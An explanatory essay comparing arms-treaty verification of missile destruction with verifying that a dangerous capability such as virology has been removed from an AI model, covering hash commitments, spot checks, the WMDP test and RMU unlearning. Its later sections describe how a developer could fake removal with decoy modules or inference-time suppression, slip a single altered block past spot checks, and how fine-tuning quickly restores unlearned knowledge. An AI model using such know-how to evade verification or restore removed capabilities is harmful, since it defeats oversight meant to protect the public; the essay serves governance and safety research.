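# Can AI models be designed so that removing a capability is cheap to verify?

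## How arms treaties made destruction visible, and what an AI model consists of

In arms control, verification is how one state checks that another has kept a promise. In the late 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to verify that weapons had been eliminated by having the owner burn, crush or saw them up while the other side's inspectors watched. The final check required little more than eyesight, a measuring tape and two signatures.

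AI raises a related problem. The large models behind chatbots hold a great deal of knowledge in one place, and some of it, such as detailed virology, could help someone make a weapon. A developer may announce that it has removed that knowledge, and a government or rival company (the verifier) may want to confirm this without trusting the developer. Can developers build or train a model so that a verifier can confirm the loss of one capability (something the model can do, or a body of knowledge it can use) with about as little effort as a Soviet colonel needed to confirm the loss of an American missile? The answer depends on what the missile inspectors could see and on what there is to see in a model.

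### One missile, from declaration to signature

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It obliged both countries to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In treaty language, "elimination" means destroying a weapon, while "conversion" means altering it so that it can no longer do one particular thing. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 1993), the official history of the American inspection agency, gives the declared totals as 846 American missiles and 1,846 Soviet ones. The American total included 169 Pershing IAs, and the elimination of one of these illustrates the procedure.

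When the treaty entered into force on 1 June 1988, the two governments exchanged data that listed twelve elimination sites and the type of missile that would go to each. For sixty days from 1 July, American teams of ten were allowed to visit 130 Soviet missile sites and related facilities, and Soviet teams were allowed to visit 31 American ones in the United States and Western Europe. Each side could compare the other's data with what was at the sites before much of it was eliminated.

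The US Army then moved the missile to its listed site, the Longhorn Army Ammunition Plant in Marshall, Texas. The owner had to give thirty days' notice, including the site's coordinates and an expected date, and the inspecting side had to announce its arrival 72 hours ahead.

At the site both sides followed the *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems*, signed along with the treaty. Immediately before the destruction, an inspector from the other side confirmed and recorded the type and number of the items. The inspector also checked that the missile's stages (the rocket sections that fire one after another) carried no instruments for collecting data, presumably so that the owner could not use the burn as an engine test. An inspector then kept the stages in view until the burning ended.

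Harahan describes the first American elimination, which took place on 8 September 1988. Twelve Soviet inspectors examined two Pershing IA stages and watched a crew bolt them into test stands. The motors then fired in front of Vice President George Bush and almost a hundred journalists. The protocol still required the owner to burn, crush, flatten or blow up any fuel, nozzles and motor casings that remained, and to crush or flatten the front section. A representative of the owner and the leader of the inspection team then confirmed in writing what they had seen destroyed. The last Pershing IA was burned on 6 July 1989, five months ahead of the deadline, and the last of 654 Soviet SS-20s was eliminated in May 1991.

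The procedures in the elimination protocol were meant to give a reliable count and "to preclude the possibility of restoration" of the items for forbidden purposes. The second aim explains some rules that otherwise look fussy. Crews had to cut launchers in two at places "that are not assembly joints", because a mechanic can bolt a part back on at a joint. They had to slice cruise missile airframes lengthwise and cut at least 0.78 metres of chassis from behind the rear axle of the truck that carried the SS-20. Each side could choose its own tools, as long as inspectors could watch the work.

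The Soviets made the required cuts on their SS-23 launchers and then welded sections back onto some of the vehicles, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Conversion or Elimination*, an American commentary on a later treaty. The negotiators of the later treaty added an explicit ban on reattaching the pieces.

The INF Treaty also let the owner remove the warhead and guidance system before the missile reached the site, and keep both. It eliminated the delivery systems, which are large and easy to count, but not the warheads, which are small and easy to hide. Nor did it try to show that either country had forgotten how to build a missile, which is closer to what a developer claims after removing knowledge of virology from a model.

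Verification as a whole was expected to be expensive, but its final step was cheap. Harahan reports early American estimates of up to 400 staff and an annual budget of more than $120 million, for a programme in which the two sides had the right to more than 340 inspections in the first full year. That money was also to pay for escorts, field offices on three continents and the permanent watch at a factory gate. Once inspectors had identified the stage on the stand, a dozen people with no access to the missile's design could see for themselves that it had been destroyed.

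### Serial marks, open silos and a factory gate

The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, applied the method to long-range weapons, with more careful rules about who had to inspect what. According to the treaty's *Article-by-Article Analysis*, inspectors measured a mobile missile before its destruction and read its unique identifier, a mark that tied it to an entry in the declared data. If they still could not tell what was inside a launch canister, the owner had to help, if necessary by cutting an opening in the canister or removing the missile.

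The treaty did not require inspectors to verify that a silo had been destroyed. The owner first had to move missiles and support equipment at least a kilometre away, to make pictures of the site less ambiguous. It then had to remove or destroy the silo's door, and either dig the silo out to a depth of at least eight metres or blow it up to a depth of at least six. The hole had to stay open for ninety days so that the other side could see it with its "national technical means", the treaty's term for satellites and similar equipment that a country operates by itself.

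Verification for heavy bombers combined inspectors with satellites, because watching the whole dismantling would have kept inspectors on site for too long. For the bombers that counted most heavily against the limits, those with long-range nuclear cruise missiles, inspectors could come at the start to confirm the type, since a cheat might cut up a less important aircraft instead. Inspectors were the expensive part of the process, and the type was the one thing satellites could not confirm. The crew then cut off the tail at a place that was obviously not a joint, removed the wings and cut the remaining fuselage in two. The pieces lay in the open for ninety days so that satellites could see them.

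These measures covered only listed weapons, and a country could destroy every missile on its list while a factory made more. The INF Treaty addressed new production by letting each side station up to thirty inspectors around the clock outside one plant on the other's territory, for three to thirteen years. Soviet inspectors went to Magna, Utah, where a plant had made rocket motors for the Pershing II. Americans went to Votkinsk, where the Soviets had assembled the SS-20. Votkinsk was an awkward case because, as Harahan notes, the plant there also assembled the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty did not ban. Phyllis Sanders, a nurse who served there, recalled twelve-hour shifts in a small metal building full of monitoring equipment, watching the traffic that left the plant.

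The inspectors could work from outside the plant, weighing and measuring any vehicle that left. A vehicle too small or too light to be carrying the forbidden missile could leave without further checks. The method worked because an SS-20 cannot be made small or light enough to hide in such a vehicle.

### The bombers and launch tubes that Russia could not confirm

Conversion was harder to verify than destruction, because a converted weapon still exists. Under START, an owner who wanted a bomber to stop counting as nuclear had to modify its weapons bays and remove or modify its external attachment points so that it could not carry nuclear arms. The aircraft then had to go straight to a viewing site before it could fly again, and the other side had twenty days to inspect it there.

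Conversion became a serious dispute under START's successor, New START, which entered into force on 5 February 2011 and gave both sides seven years to meet its limits. These included 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes the second limit as a guard against "break out", in which a country keeps many empty launchers and fills them quickly once it decides to leave the treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020), the verification rules were less costly and complex than START's.

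To get under the limits the United States converted 56 launch tubes for Trident missiles on its submarines and 41 B-52H bombers, and stopped counting them. When the deadline arrived in February 2018, Russia announced that it could not confirm that these weapons had become incapable of their nuclear role. For the tubes, the work reportedly consisted of removing the gas generators that push the missile out and bolting the covers shut. Under START the owner of a submarine who wanted to eliminate its tubes had to cut out the whole missile section, or remove the tubes together with the surrounding hull. The later and lighter procedure saved a great deal of work, and a shipyard could plausibly undo it. (Russia had itself reportedly complained about the cost of the older procedures.)

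*Understanding the Dispute Over New START* (Bugos, 2023) describes both sides' positions. Russia said the United States had not converted the weapons in a way that the treaty approved and Russia could confirm, and by February 2023 its foreign ministry was alleging a "material breach". The United States responded that it had exhibited the converted launchers and bombers, and that Russia could examine them as the treaty allowed. American officials also argued that the treaty did not require conversions to be irreversible.

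The American case looks fairly good under the letter of the treaty, because the parties had agreed on a choice of procedures that included removing a critical component. But the treaty also entitled the other side to confirm the result. If the procedure was ambiguous, the treaty provided for a demonstration but did not require the owner to make it convincing. Inspectors had difficulty confirming the bomber conversions by sight because a nuclear B-52 differs from a conventional one mostly in equipment and connections inside the aircraft. An inspector who finds an empty space there learns only that it is empty on that day.

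This means that inspectors have to keep checking a reversible change, whereas they need to check a burned missile only once. The American answer depended on Russian inspectors being able to come back, but both sides paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia told the United States that it would not admit inspectors to its nuclear weapons facilities, and on 21 February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's part in the treaty. According to the US State Department (2025), the United States took countermeasures that year, ending its data updates on 1 March and withholding notifications from 1 June. By the end of 2023 the Deep Cuts Commission (2023), a group of arms-control specialists, judged that each side could probably still count the other's missiles, launchers and bombers with its own satellites, but would become less sure how many warheads were deployed.

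Besides the bolted launch tubes, Russia's list of grievances in 2023 included sanctions, Ukrainian strikes on Russian bases, and the British and French arsenals. Bugos quotes analysts who thought the suspension was really about the war in Ukraine. The tubes therefore should not be blamed for the treaty's collapse, but the ambiguous conversions gave Russia a complaint that the United States could not settle by showing it wreckage.

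New START expired in February 2026, leaving no formal limits on US and Russian strategic arsenals, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026). On 19 November 2026, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin issued a declaration in Shenzhen that promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026) reports that a day later Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said there were no grounds to speak of formal talks beginning, whether between two countries or three.

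The principle in these cases is to choose a method of removal based on what the other side can see. Cutting a launcher at a joint and cutting it half a metre away disable it equally well at first, but only the second cut gives an inspector much evidence that it will still be disabled a year later. Whether this principle applies to AI depends on several premises about models, most of which concern how a model stores knowledge.

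### What an AI model consists of

A model is a file of numbers, called weights or parameters, together with a fairly short program that uses them. A large language model, which reads and writes text, has billions of weights. If each weight takes two bytes, a model with 100 billion of them takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who has the file can copy it for almost nothing.

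The program combines the weights with an input by simple arithmetic. Its basic unit, loosely named after the brain cell, is the neuron. A neuron takes several numbers, multiplies each by a weight of its own, adds up the results and passes the sum on. In one common design it passes on zero if the sum is negative:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights and b is one more weight that shifts the total. Many neurons form a layer, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. A language model has dozens of layers, some of which use other arithmetic to let one word in a passage affect how the model processes another. The program first turns the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. The last layer gives a probability for every token that could come next. The program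 picks one, adds it to the text and repeats.

The weights start out as random numbers, and a training run adjusts them. The computer takes a passage from a very large collection of text and has the model predict each next token. It scores each prediction with a number called the loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3.

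The computer then works out, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight went up slightly. The full list of these slopes, one for every weight in the model, is the gradient. Each weight then moves a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

new w = old w − (learning rate) × (slope for w)

For example, suppose a neuron has inputs 1 and 2, weights 0.5 and −0.1, and b fixed at zero. Its output is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. If the right answer is 1 and the loss is the square of the error, the loss is 0.49. The slopes are −1.4 for the first weight and −2.8 for the second. With a learning rate of 0.05, the weights become 0.57 and 0.04, and the output for the same inputs rises to 0.65, which halves the error. A real training run updates billions of weights at each step, using slopes averaged over a batch of many passages, and takes a great many steps.

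The same arithmetic makes knowledge hard to find in the finished file. A passage on how viruses enter cells produces a slope for nearly every weight in the model, so learning from it nudges nearly all of them. Passages on cooking and tax law nudge the same weights again. No part of the file is labeled "virology", and a person reading the numbers cannot tell which of them matter for it. Ordinary training uses every entry of the gradient, but a developer can set chosen entries to zero before the update, so that a given passage changes only weights picked in advance.

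During a training run, the developer periodically saves the weights. Each saved copy is called a checkpoint, and its original purpose is to let the run resume if a machine fails. Checkpoints also document the run. Someone who has two consecutive checkpoints, the training code, and the data used between them in its original order can redo that part of the computation and check whether it leads from the first checkpoint to the second. The result may not match to the last digit, because different chips can round differently or add numbers in a different order.

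Training can also continue after the main run. Fine-tuning uses the same procedure of loss, gradient and small steps, but it starts from finished weights and uses far less data, sometimes only a few hundred examples. It takes a tiny fraction of the original run's computation because the weights already encode general knowledge of language and facts. Developers fine-tune models to hold a conversation, follow instructions or decline certain requests. Anyone else who has the weights can also fine-tune the model for their own purposes.

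Whether outside testers have a model's weights depends on how the developer releases the model. Many companies keep the weights on their own servers. Users send in text and get text back, so an outside tester can do little more than ask questions and read the answers. Other developers publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight. Anyone can then copy the model, run it, examine its internals and fine-tune it, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

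A verifier with the complete file can read every number in the model, which is more access than any inspector had to a Pershing missile. But the file has no visible sign of removal comparable to a severed tail. A model that has learned virology and one that was never trained on it can have the same number of weights in the same arrangement, in files of exactly the same size.

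## The case for carrying the principle over to AI models, in four premises

Suppose a developer owns a model whose weights take up one terabyte, or 500 billion weights at two bytes each. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives about that size for the top open-weight models. The developer says it trained the model so that detailed virology sits in a module, a marked group of parameters that it can delete as a unit. The module takes up 20 gigabytes, or two percent of the file. The developer has promised a rival to delete it. The rival does not trust the developer, employs good engineers, and would like a copy of the whole model, so the developer has to prove that the virology is gone without handing over everything else.

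The argument that this could be as easy to check as a burned Pershing has four premises:

1. The capability sits in an identifiable part of the model.
2. An outsider can confirm cheaply, without learning secrets, that the part is gone from the model in use.
3. No other copy of the part remains.
4. Rebuilding the part takes longer than noticing the attempt.

If all four premises are true, the rival can easily confirm that the developer has lost the capability, and can expect to find out in time if the developer tries to get it back. The conclusion depends on all four. By choosing how to train the model, the developer can influence where the capability sits and how easily others can check that it is gone. The developer may also be able to make retraining slower. But no training method stops someone from copying the model file before the deletion.

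### From missiles to weights

The parts of a missile were easy to identify because both sides had listed them and inspectors could see them. But the banned SS-20 looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from their warheads. START went further and required different types of missile to have features that made them distinguishable (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). A developer who trains virology into a module is attempting something similar, by arranging the model in advance so that others can identify the part that holds the virology capability.

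One objection is that ordinary training spreads each subject over nearly all the weights, and no instrument can check weights the way the neutron detector checked warheads. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a model's internal parts do, comes closest, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that it is not yet mature enough to produce evidence that AI experts would generally accept. Until it is, the rival has only the developer's word that a given block of weights contains the virology knowledge.

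Confirming the loss without learning secrets was fairly simple when inspectors could watch a missile stage burn, but harder when the weapon stayed in service. Under New START, inspectors had to count the warheads on a missile without studying them, so the owner opened the front end and put a soft cover over the contents, as Baker describes. Nobody has an equally simple cover for a model. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on arms control and AI, describes the general difficulty as "The Signal and the Secret Travel Together". Reading the weights would give a rival the most evidence, but would also let it copy them. Asking the model questions protects the weights but shows only how it answers those questions.

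The inspector's competence is also a problem. Several works compare AI with the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. One of them, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), argues that a physical check does not require an inspector as capable as the party under inspection, but a check on capability does. A nurse could work a full shift at the Votkinsk gate, but checking whether a model still has expert knowledge of virology requires some expert knowledge of virology, either the inspector's own or someone else's.

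Even for weapons, the premise that no other copy remains was never certain. Each missile was in one place at a time, but a country could still hide things. According to Baker, Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all pursued nuclear weapons at secret facilities while under IAEA agreements designed to check declared ones. Iraq ran part of its programme in buildings next to the sites that inspectors were visiting. The premise is much weaker for a model, because developers train on many instances of the weights, spread over many chips, and save checkpoints along the way. Barnett concludes that other states might be unable to verify the deletion of every copy even if the developer had deleted them all, and he calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

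Rebuilding is a matter of timing. The premise holds if

time to rebuild > time between checks + time to respond

The IAEA schedules its inspections by roughly this rule. It estimates how long a country would need to turn diverted material into a weapon, and visits every one, three or twelve months depending on the material. Critics say these intervals are out of date because modern enrichment is faster. For new SS-20s, the inspectors stationed permanently at Votkinsk would have given the warning.

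A developer that has deleted its virology module still has the other 98 percent of the model, and fine-tuning that on virology texts would take far less computation than the original training run. According to Barnett, training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, while running it takes only a few. The fewer GPUs retraining needs, the harder it is for anyone to notice. Daley says a monitoring system that detects a forbidden training run only after the model has been trained and copied "provides information, not a warning".

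### What researchers on AI treaties think carries over

In a 2023 report, Baker argued for what he called qualified optimism about verifying AI treaties. He reviewed three families of nuclear agreements, which aimed to prevent the spread of weapons, limit American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and ban tests. The strongest widely used verification system in each family had no known major failure. Baker argued that, with preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI treaties would be no greater than those nuclear inspectors had already managed. States would need affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets. They would also need to start with an incomplete system that could grow, as the IAEA did when it began with research reactors and only later covered all declared nuclear facilities.

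Baker's argument was about rules on training runs that use thousands of specialised chips, with mechanisms on the chips doing the checking. Chips are like missiles in some respects, since they are physical objects that come from a few factories and that inspectors can count. A claim that a model has lost its virology capability is a claim about software. An appendix to the same report lists this as a major difference, because nuclear verification never had to catch violations by examining code or models and offers no obvious analogue. Baker's optimism therefore helps the developer in the example only indirectly.

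Most of the later work is also limited to hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with notes, cites the hundreds of on-site inspections in START's first years and the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which states have declared 97 production facilities and verifiably destroyed most of them. But under the draft, inspectors would check the location and activity of AI chips, which states would gather into monitored facilities.

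Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, distinguish between checking that declared uses of large-scale computing are what the owner says they are and checking that there are no undeclared uses. They describe six layers of evidence, from security features inside chips to whistleblowers and spies, and think states could eventually become confident in them, though many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, similarly judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computations today but could after five years of serious effort. They think the new difficulty is making credible claims about which rules a computation followed.

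*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) comes closer to the example, because one goal it examines is showing that the model an outsider tests is the same one the developer uses. Scher and Thiergart expect basic tools for this soon, but warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. They say states can often make up for technical shortcomings with more access, such as physical inspections. That access is less helpful to a developer who is mainly worried about the inspector.

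The doubts raised in 2026 go beyond the state of the technology. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, drew on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. They found precedents for an AI inspectorate, but also weaknesses in the comparison. One is the gap in pay. They put an international inspector's salary at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for a senior engineer at a leading AI company. Another is that AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so inspection rules would need constant revision. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that the nuclear non-proliferation system took decades to build and still has significant gaps.

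Their most interesting point here is that dual use makes inspection harder. Sarin, a nerve agent, has no civilian use, so an inspector only has to check whether it is present. But the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so the inspector has to judge whether a capability is dangerous. A deletable module looks attractive partly because the inspector would again only have to check whether a particular listed thing is still present.

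Daley's scepticism is more political. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The governments, not the seismologists, set these numbers according to how much doubt they would accept. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to tell from earthquakes. Daley expects a similar problem to reinforce itself with AI. A state that fears spying restricts access, the restriction leaves doubt about compliance, and domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks. He wants monitoring channels that separate evidence of compliance from all other information in a way the inspected side can audit, but he considers it unproven that this can work for large AI data centres against a hostile state.

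In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear case and accepts many of the differences that critics raise. She argues that the comparison can still be useful where the two fields differ, since learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is a lesson too. That seems the right way to use the missile comparison here. The burned stage sets a standard for removal that is easy to verify and permanent, and a proposal for AI models can fall short of it at several points.

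### What "cheap to verify" means

The natural yardstick for the cost of a check is the cost of training the model. A rival that trusts nothing could always demand that the developer train a new model from scratch, without any virology texts, while the rival watches every step. That would be convincing and absurdly expensive. So the first quantity to look at is

r = (all that the verifier spends on checking) / (cost of training the model)

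The numerator of r includes the cost of computing, staff and equipment, and of any repeat checks for as long as the promise lasts. Watching a full retraining gives an r of about one or more. Here "cheap" means an r of one percent or less, so that a hundred checks cost no more than one training run, though the exact threshold is a convention.

Suppose training took 10,000 GPUs for 100 days, or 24 million GPU-hours. At an assumed price of two dollars an hour, training would cost $48 million, and one percent of that is $480,000. That would buy a lot of computing, but it would pay only four or five inspectors for a year at the salaries that Andersson Sundén and colleagues give. A check that needs people on site indefinitely is therefore unlikely to count as cheap.

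Two other conditions cannot be included in the ratio. The first is the access the verifier needs, which may mean questioning the model, reading its weights, examining the training records, or visiting the data centre. The second is what the verifier learns beyond the capability's removal. If the developer handed over the model file, the rival would spend very little on the check but would also have the developer's model. A check is cheap in the full sense only if r is small, the access is limited, and the rival learns almost nothing else.

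The developer's own costs are not part of r, but they affect whether the developer will agree to the check. According to Baker, American military services complained about the cost of elimination procedures and interruptions from inspections, and the New START negotiators streamlined the inspections partly for that reason. As the dispute over the launch tubes suggests, a saving for the owner can mean the other side sees less.

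### Comparing the file before and after

One part of the rival's problem is confirming that the models before and after the deletion differ only in the module. This part has a solution that easily meets this definition. It relies on the developer publishing a commitment, which is a short fingerprint of a file, in advance.

The fingerprint comes from a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string, often 32 bytes long. The same file always gives the same string, changing one bit gives an unrelated string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. A developer that publishes its model's hash in January therefore cannot present a different file in June as the January model. Cryptographers call this property "binding". A good commitment is also "hiding", meaning it reveals nothing about the file. A bare hash is not fully hiding,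 because a rival with a stolen copy could hash it and check whether the strings match. The developer prevents this by hashing the file together with a secret random number.

A single hash for the whole terabyte can show that something changed, but not where. For that the developer uses a tree-shaped hash, known as a Merkle tree:

1. It cuts the file into blocks of one megabyte, which gives a million blocks, and hashes each block with its own random number.
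2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves half as many.
3. It repeats this about twenty times, until a single hash, the root, is left.

The developer publishes only the root. To prove later that a particular block belongs to the file, it reveals the block, its random number and the twenty neighbouring hashes on the path to the root, which total 640 bytes. Anyone can then recompute the path and check whether it ends at the published root.

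In the example, the developer publishes the root of the old file, overwrites the module's 20,000 blocks with zeros, and publishes a second root. (A neuron whose weights are all zero outputs zero, so this has the same effect as removing it.) The other 980,000 blocks keep the same contents and random numbers, so their hashes don't change. The developer sends the rival both lists of block hashes, at 32 megabytes each. The rival recomputes both roots and checks that the 980,000 hashes are identical. The developer also reveals the new random numbers for the 20,000 overwritten blocks, so the rival can confirm that each contains only zeros. All this takes about a minute on an ordinary computer. The rival learns the module's size and position but nothing about any other weight.

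So far the rival has compared two lists that the developer supplied. To check that the second list matches the model in use, a machine has to read that model's file and hash it. At one gigabyte a second, a terabyte takes 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, and reading the old file as well brings the total to 33 minutes. Several machines can easily share the work because each block has its own hash. If a suitable machine rents for a dollar an hour, one reading costs about 30 cents, less than a hundred-millionth of the assumed cost of training.

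However, the machine that reads the file has access to every weight, so both sides must trust it to output the root and nothing else. Building such a machine is much harder than the hashing. Nuclear inspectors had a milder form of this problem with their instruments, which the host country checked for hidden functions and the inspectors tested against calibration standards in case the host had tampered with them.

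If the developer runs the model on a thousand servers, full readings would take 278 machine-hours, so the verifier may prefer spot checks. *PoGO* (2025), a scheme for proving that someone has done useful training work, includes a spot check in which the prover first publishes the root, and a random choice then determines which block it must open. The prover therefore cannot prepare that block specially. If one percent of the blocks on a server differ from the committed file, 230 random blocks will include at least one of them with a probability of 1 − 0.99²³⁰, or about 90 percent. The IAEA uses the same standard for detecting the diversion of its most sensitive materials from declared sites. A developer that altered only a single block would almost certainly go undetected.

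The comparison also fails if the developer repairs the model after the deletion with a little fine-tuning, since that changes nearly every weight and therefore nearly every hash. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) instead has the developer commit to the old and new weights and supply a zero-knowledge proof that the difference between them is of a permitted kind, for example that it is small overall or affects only a limited number of weights. The proof convinces the verifier of this without revealing anything else. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) also covers the training, with a proof that the final weights came from the committed starting weights by a declared procedure on committed data. A limit on how much the weights moved is still weak evidence about what the model learned, because fine-tuning can teach a good deal with small changes.

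Even without any repair, the rival has learned only that 20 gigabytes of the file are now zeros and that the rest is unchanged. This rules out moving the virology into other weights between the two commitments, but it does not show that the module ever held the virology. A developer that knew about the agreement before making the first commitment could have prepared a decoy module that held cookery instead. The old file may also survive on a portable drive, and the hashes do not show how quickly the developer could train the knowledge back in.

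The rival can detect the crudest decoy by asking both versions the same virology questions. Since nothing else changed, any difference in the answers must come from the module. But if the new version fails every question, the rival cannot tell from that alone whether the remaining 98 percent of the weights lack the knowledge or contain it without it appearing in the answers.

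## Suppressed, removed and never learned: what a test of the model can tell apart

After the deletion, the rival in the example gives the developer's model a long multiple-choice test on virology, and the model does no better than guessing. Three histories could explain this result. The developer may have suppressed the capability, so the model no longer shows it although the weights still hold it. The developer may have removed it, so that regaining it would take about as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it. Or the model may never have learned virology, because its training data contained none.

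Suppression resembles the bolted covers on the Trident tubes, because anyone with the weights and some suitable text may be able to undo it. For the rival, removing a capability is as good as the model never having learned it. The model's file doesn't show whether anything was removed, so "removed" can only mean that the model now responds to questions and further training like a model that never had the knowledge.

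### Why a low score fits all three

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used test of dangerous knowledge, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Academics and technical consultants wrote its four-option multiple-choice questions, at a cost of more than $200,000. They chose topics that border on dangerous knowledge, because a public list of truly dangerous questions would help attackers. According to *ICCU* (2026), the test has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on computer security and 408 on chemistry. Guessing scores 25 percent. To check that the rest of a model still works, researchers also run MMLU, a general-knowledge test with about 14,000 questions on 57 subjects.

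Researchers commonly take a low WMDP score and a steady MMLU score as evidence that a model has lost the dangerous knowledge and little else. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026), for example, treats lower WMDP accuracy as stronger forgetting.

But a model can score well above 25 percent without the knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer gets 46 percent of the biology questions right. They made two stricter versions of the test. One drops every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone, which leaves 868. The other, with 1,076 questions, doesn't show the model a list of choices and instead measures the probability it assigns to each answer separately.

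A model can also score 25 percent with the knowledge intact. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) demonstrates this most clearly. Its method leaves every weight unchanged and adds a step to the program that runs the model, which redirects the numbers passing between layers when the text resembles the forbidden subject. The computer-security score of Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model with seven billion weights, fell from 43.10 to 26.47 percent, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.90 to 58.05. A rival who hashed the model file before and after would get the same result, and anyone who ran the file without the extra step would have the original model back.

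A score far below 25 percent would be suspicious too. Guessing on 1,273 questions almost never gives a score as low as 15 percent, so a model that scored 15 percent would have to contain enough knowledge to avoid the right answers.

### How RMU changes a model

Most developers who want to take a subject out of a finished model would adjust its weights. This is called machine unlearning, and the best-known method for dangerous knowledge is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). It works on a model's activations, the lists of numbers that one layer passes on to the next. As *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) and *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) describe it, the procedure goes like this:

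1. Keep a frozen copy of the original model, and choose one layer to work on.
2. Pick a random direction u, which is a list of random numbers scaled to length one, and multiply it by a constant c. The result is a fixed, meaningless target.
3. Run "forget" text, such as papers on dangerous viruses, through the model. Measure how far the activations at the chosen layer are from the target.
4. Run "retain" text, such as encyclopedia articles, through both copies. Measure how far the model's activations have drifted from those of the frozen copy.
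5. Add the two distances, with a weighting α for the second, and use the sum as the loss for ordinary fine-tuning.

In symbols, with h for the activations of the model and h₀ for those of the frozen copy:

loss = ‖h(forget text) − c·u‖² + α ‖h(retain text) − h₀(retain text)‖²

Suppose the layer passes on only two numbers. A passage about viruses gives (3, 4), and the target is (8, 6), so the first distance is 5² + 2² = 29. A passage about cookery gives (2, 1) in both copies, so the second distance is zero. After some updates, the virus passage might give (7.5, 5.8), a distance of 0.29, and the cookery passage (2.1, 1), a distance of 0.01. Training fitted the later layers to (3, 4) for text about viruses, so they produce nonsense when they receive (7.5, 5.8).

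Li and colleagues describe a similar method, CUT, which replaces the random direction with the difference between the model's activations for "You are a novice at [topic]" and "You are an expert at [topic]". On Zephyr-7B it cut the biology score from 65.5 to 29.3 percent and the computer-security score from 42.9 to 24.9, while the MMLU score fell only from 58.5 to 57.0. Scores on ordinary virology and computer security, which are close to the targeted material, also dropped sharply.

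Li and colleagues found it enough to update three layers, which in a 32-layer model leaves the other 29 unchanged, along with whatever knowledge they held. Still, they had some reason to think that they had done more than hide the knowledge. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read an answer directly from a model's activations, did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for a prompt that would extract the answers succeeded in fewer than 50 steps on the original version of a larger model, but failed after 2,500 steps on the edited version. However, neither check tested what happens when someone changes the weights, as a determined user of an open-weight model would.

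*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) measures, among other things, how RMU changes the perplexity of the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token. It rose roughly 10,000-fold on the texts that RMU targeted and roughly 100-fold on related texts that the model should have kept, and it did not change on general text. A factor of 10,000 adds about 9.2 to the loss, and a model that guessed evenly among 100,000 tokens would have a loss of about 11.5. The edited model therefore comes close to failing at every word of the targeted texts, including "the" and "of", whereas a model that had never studied virology would still predict ordinary English.

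An inspector who has the weights can take damage on this scale as a sign of an edit, but can infer much less from its absence. Ataee and Triantafillou compared twelve methods and found that similar scores could go with very different changes inside the model. They also caution that even a large internal change does not prove that the knowledge is gone.

### How quickly further training brings the knowledge back

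Fine-tuning has undone nearly every method of this type that researchers have attacked with it. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed earlier work and found that attackers could consistently reverse existing protections within several hundred fine-tuning steps. Ataee and Triantafillou cite a 2026 result in which a single step was enough.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested RMU on models of up to 1.8 billion weights, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They then fine-tuned the models on medical papers. The loss on medical text started out very high, as intended, but fell steeply almost at once. RMU also held up less well in larger models, which is a bad sign for using it on a model with 500 billion weights.

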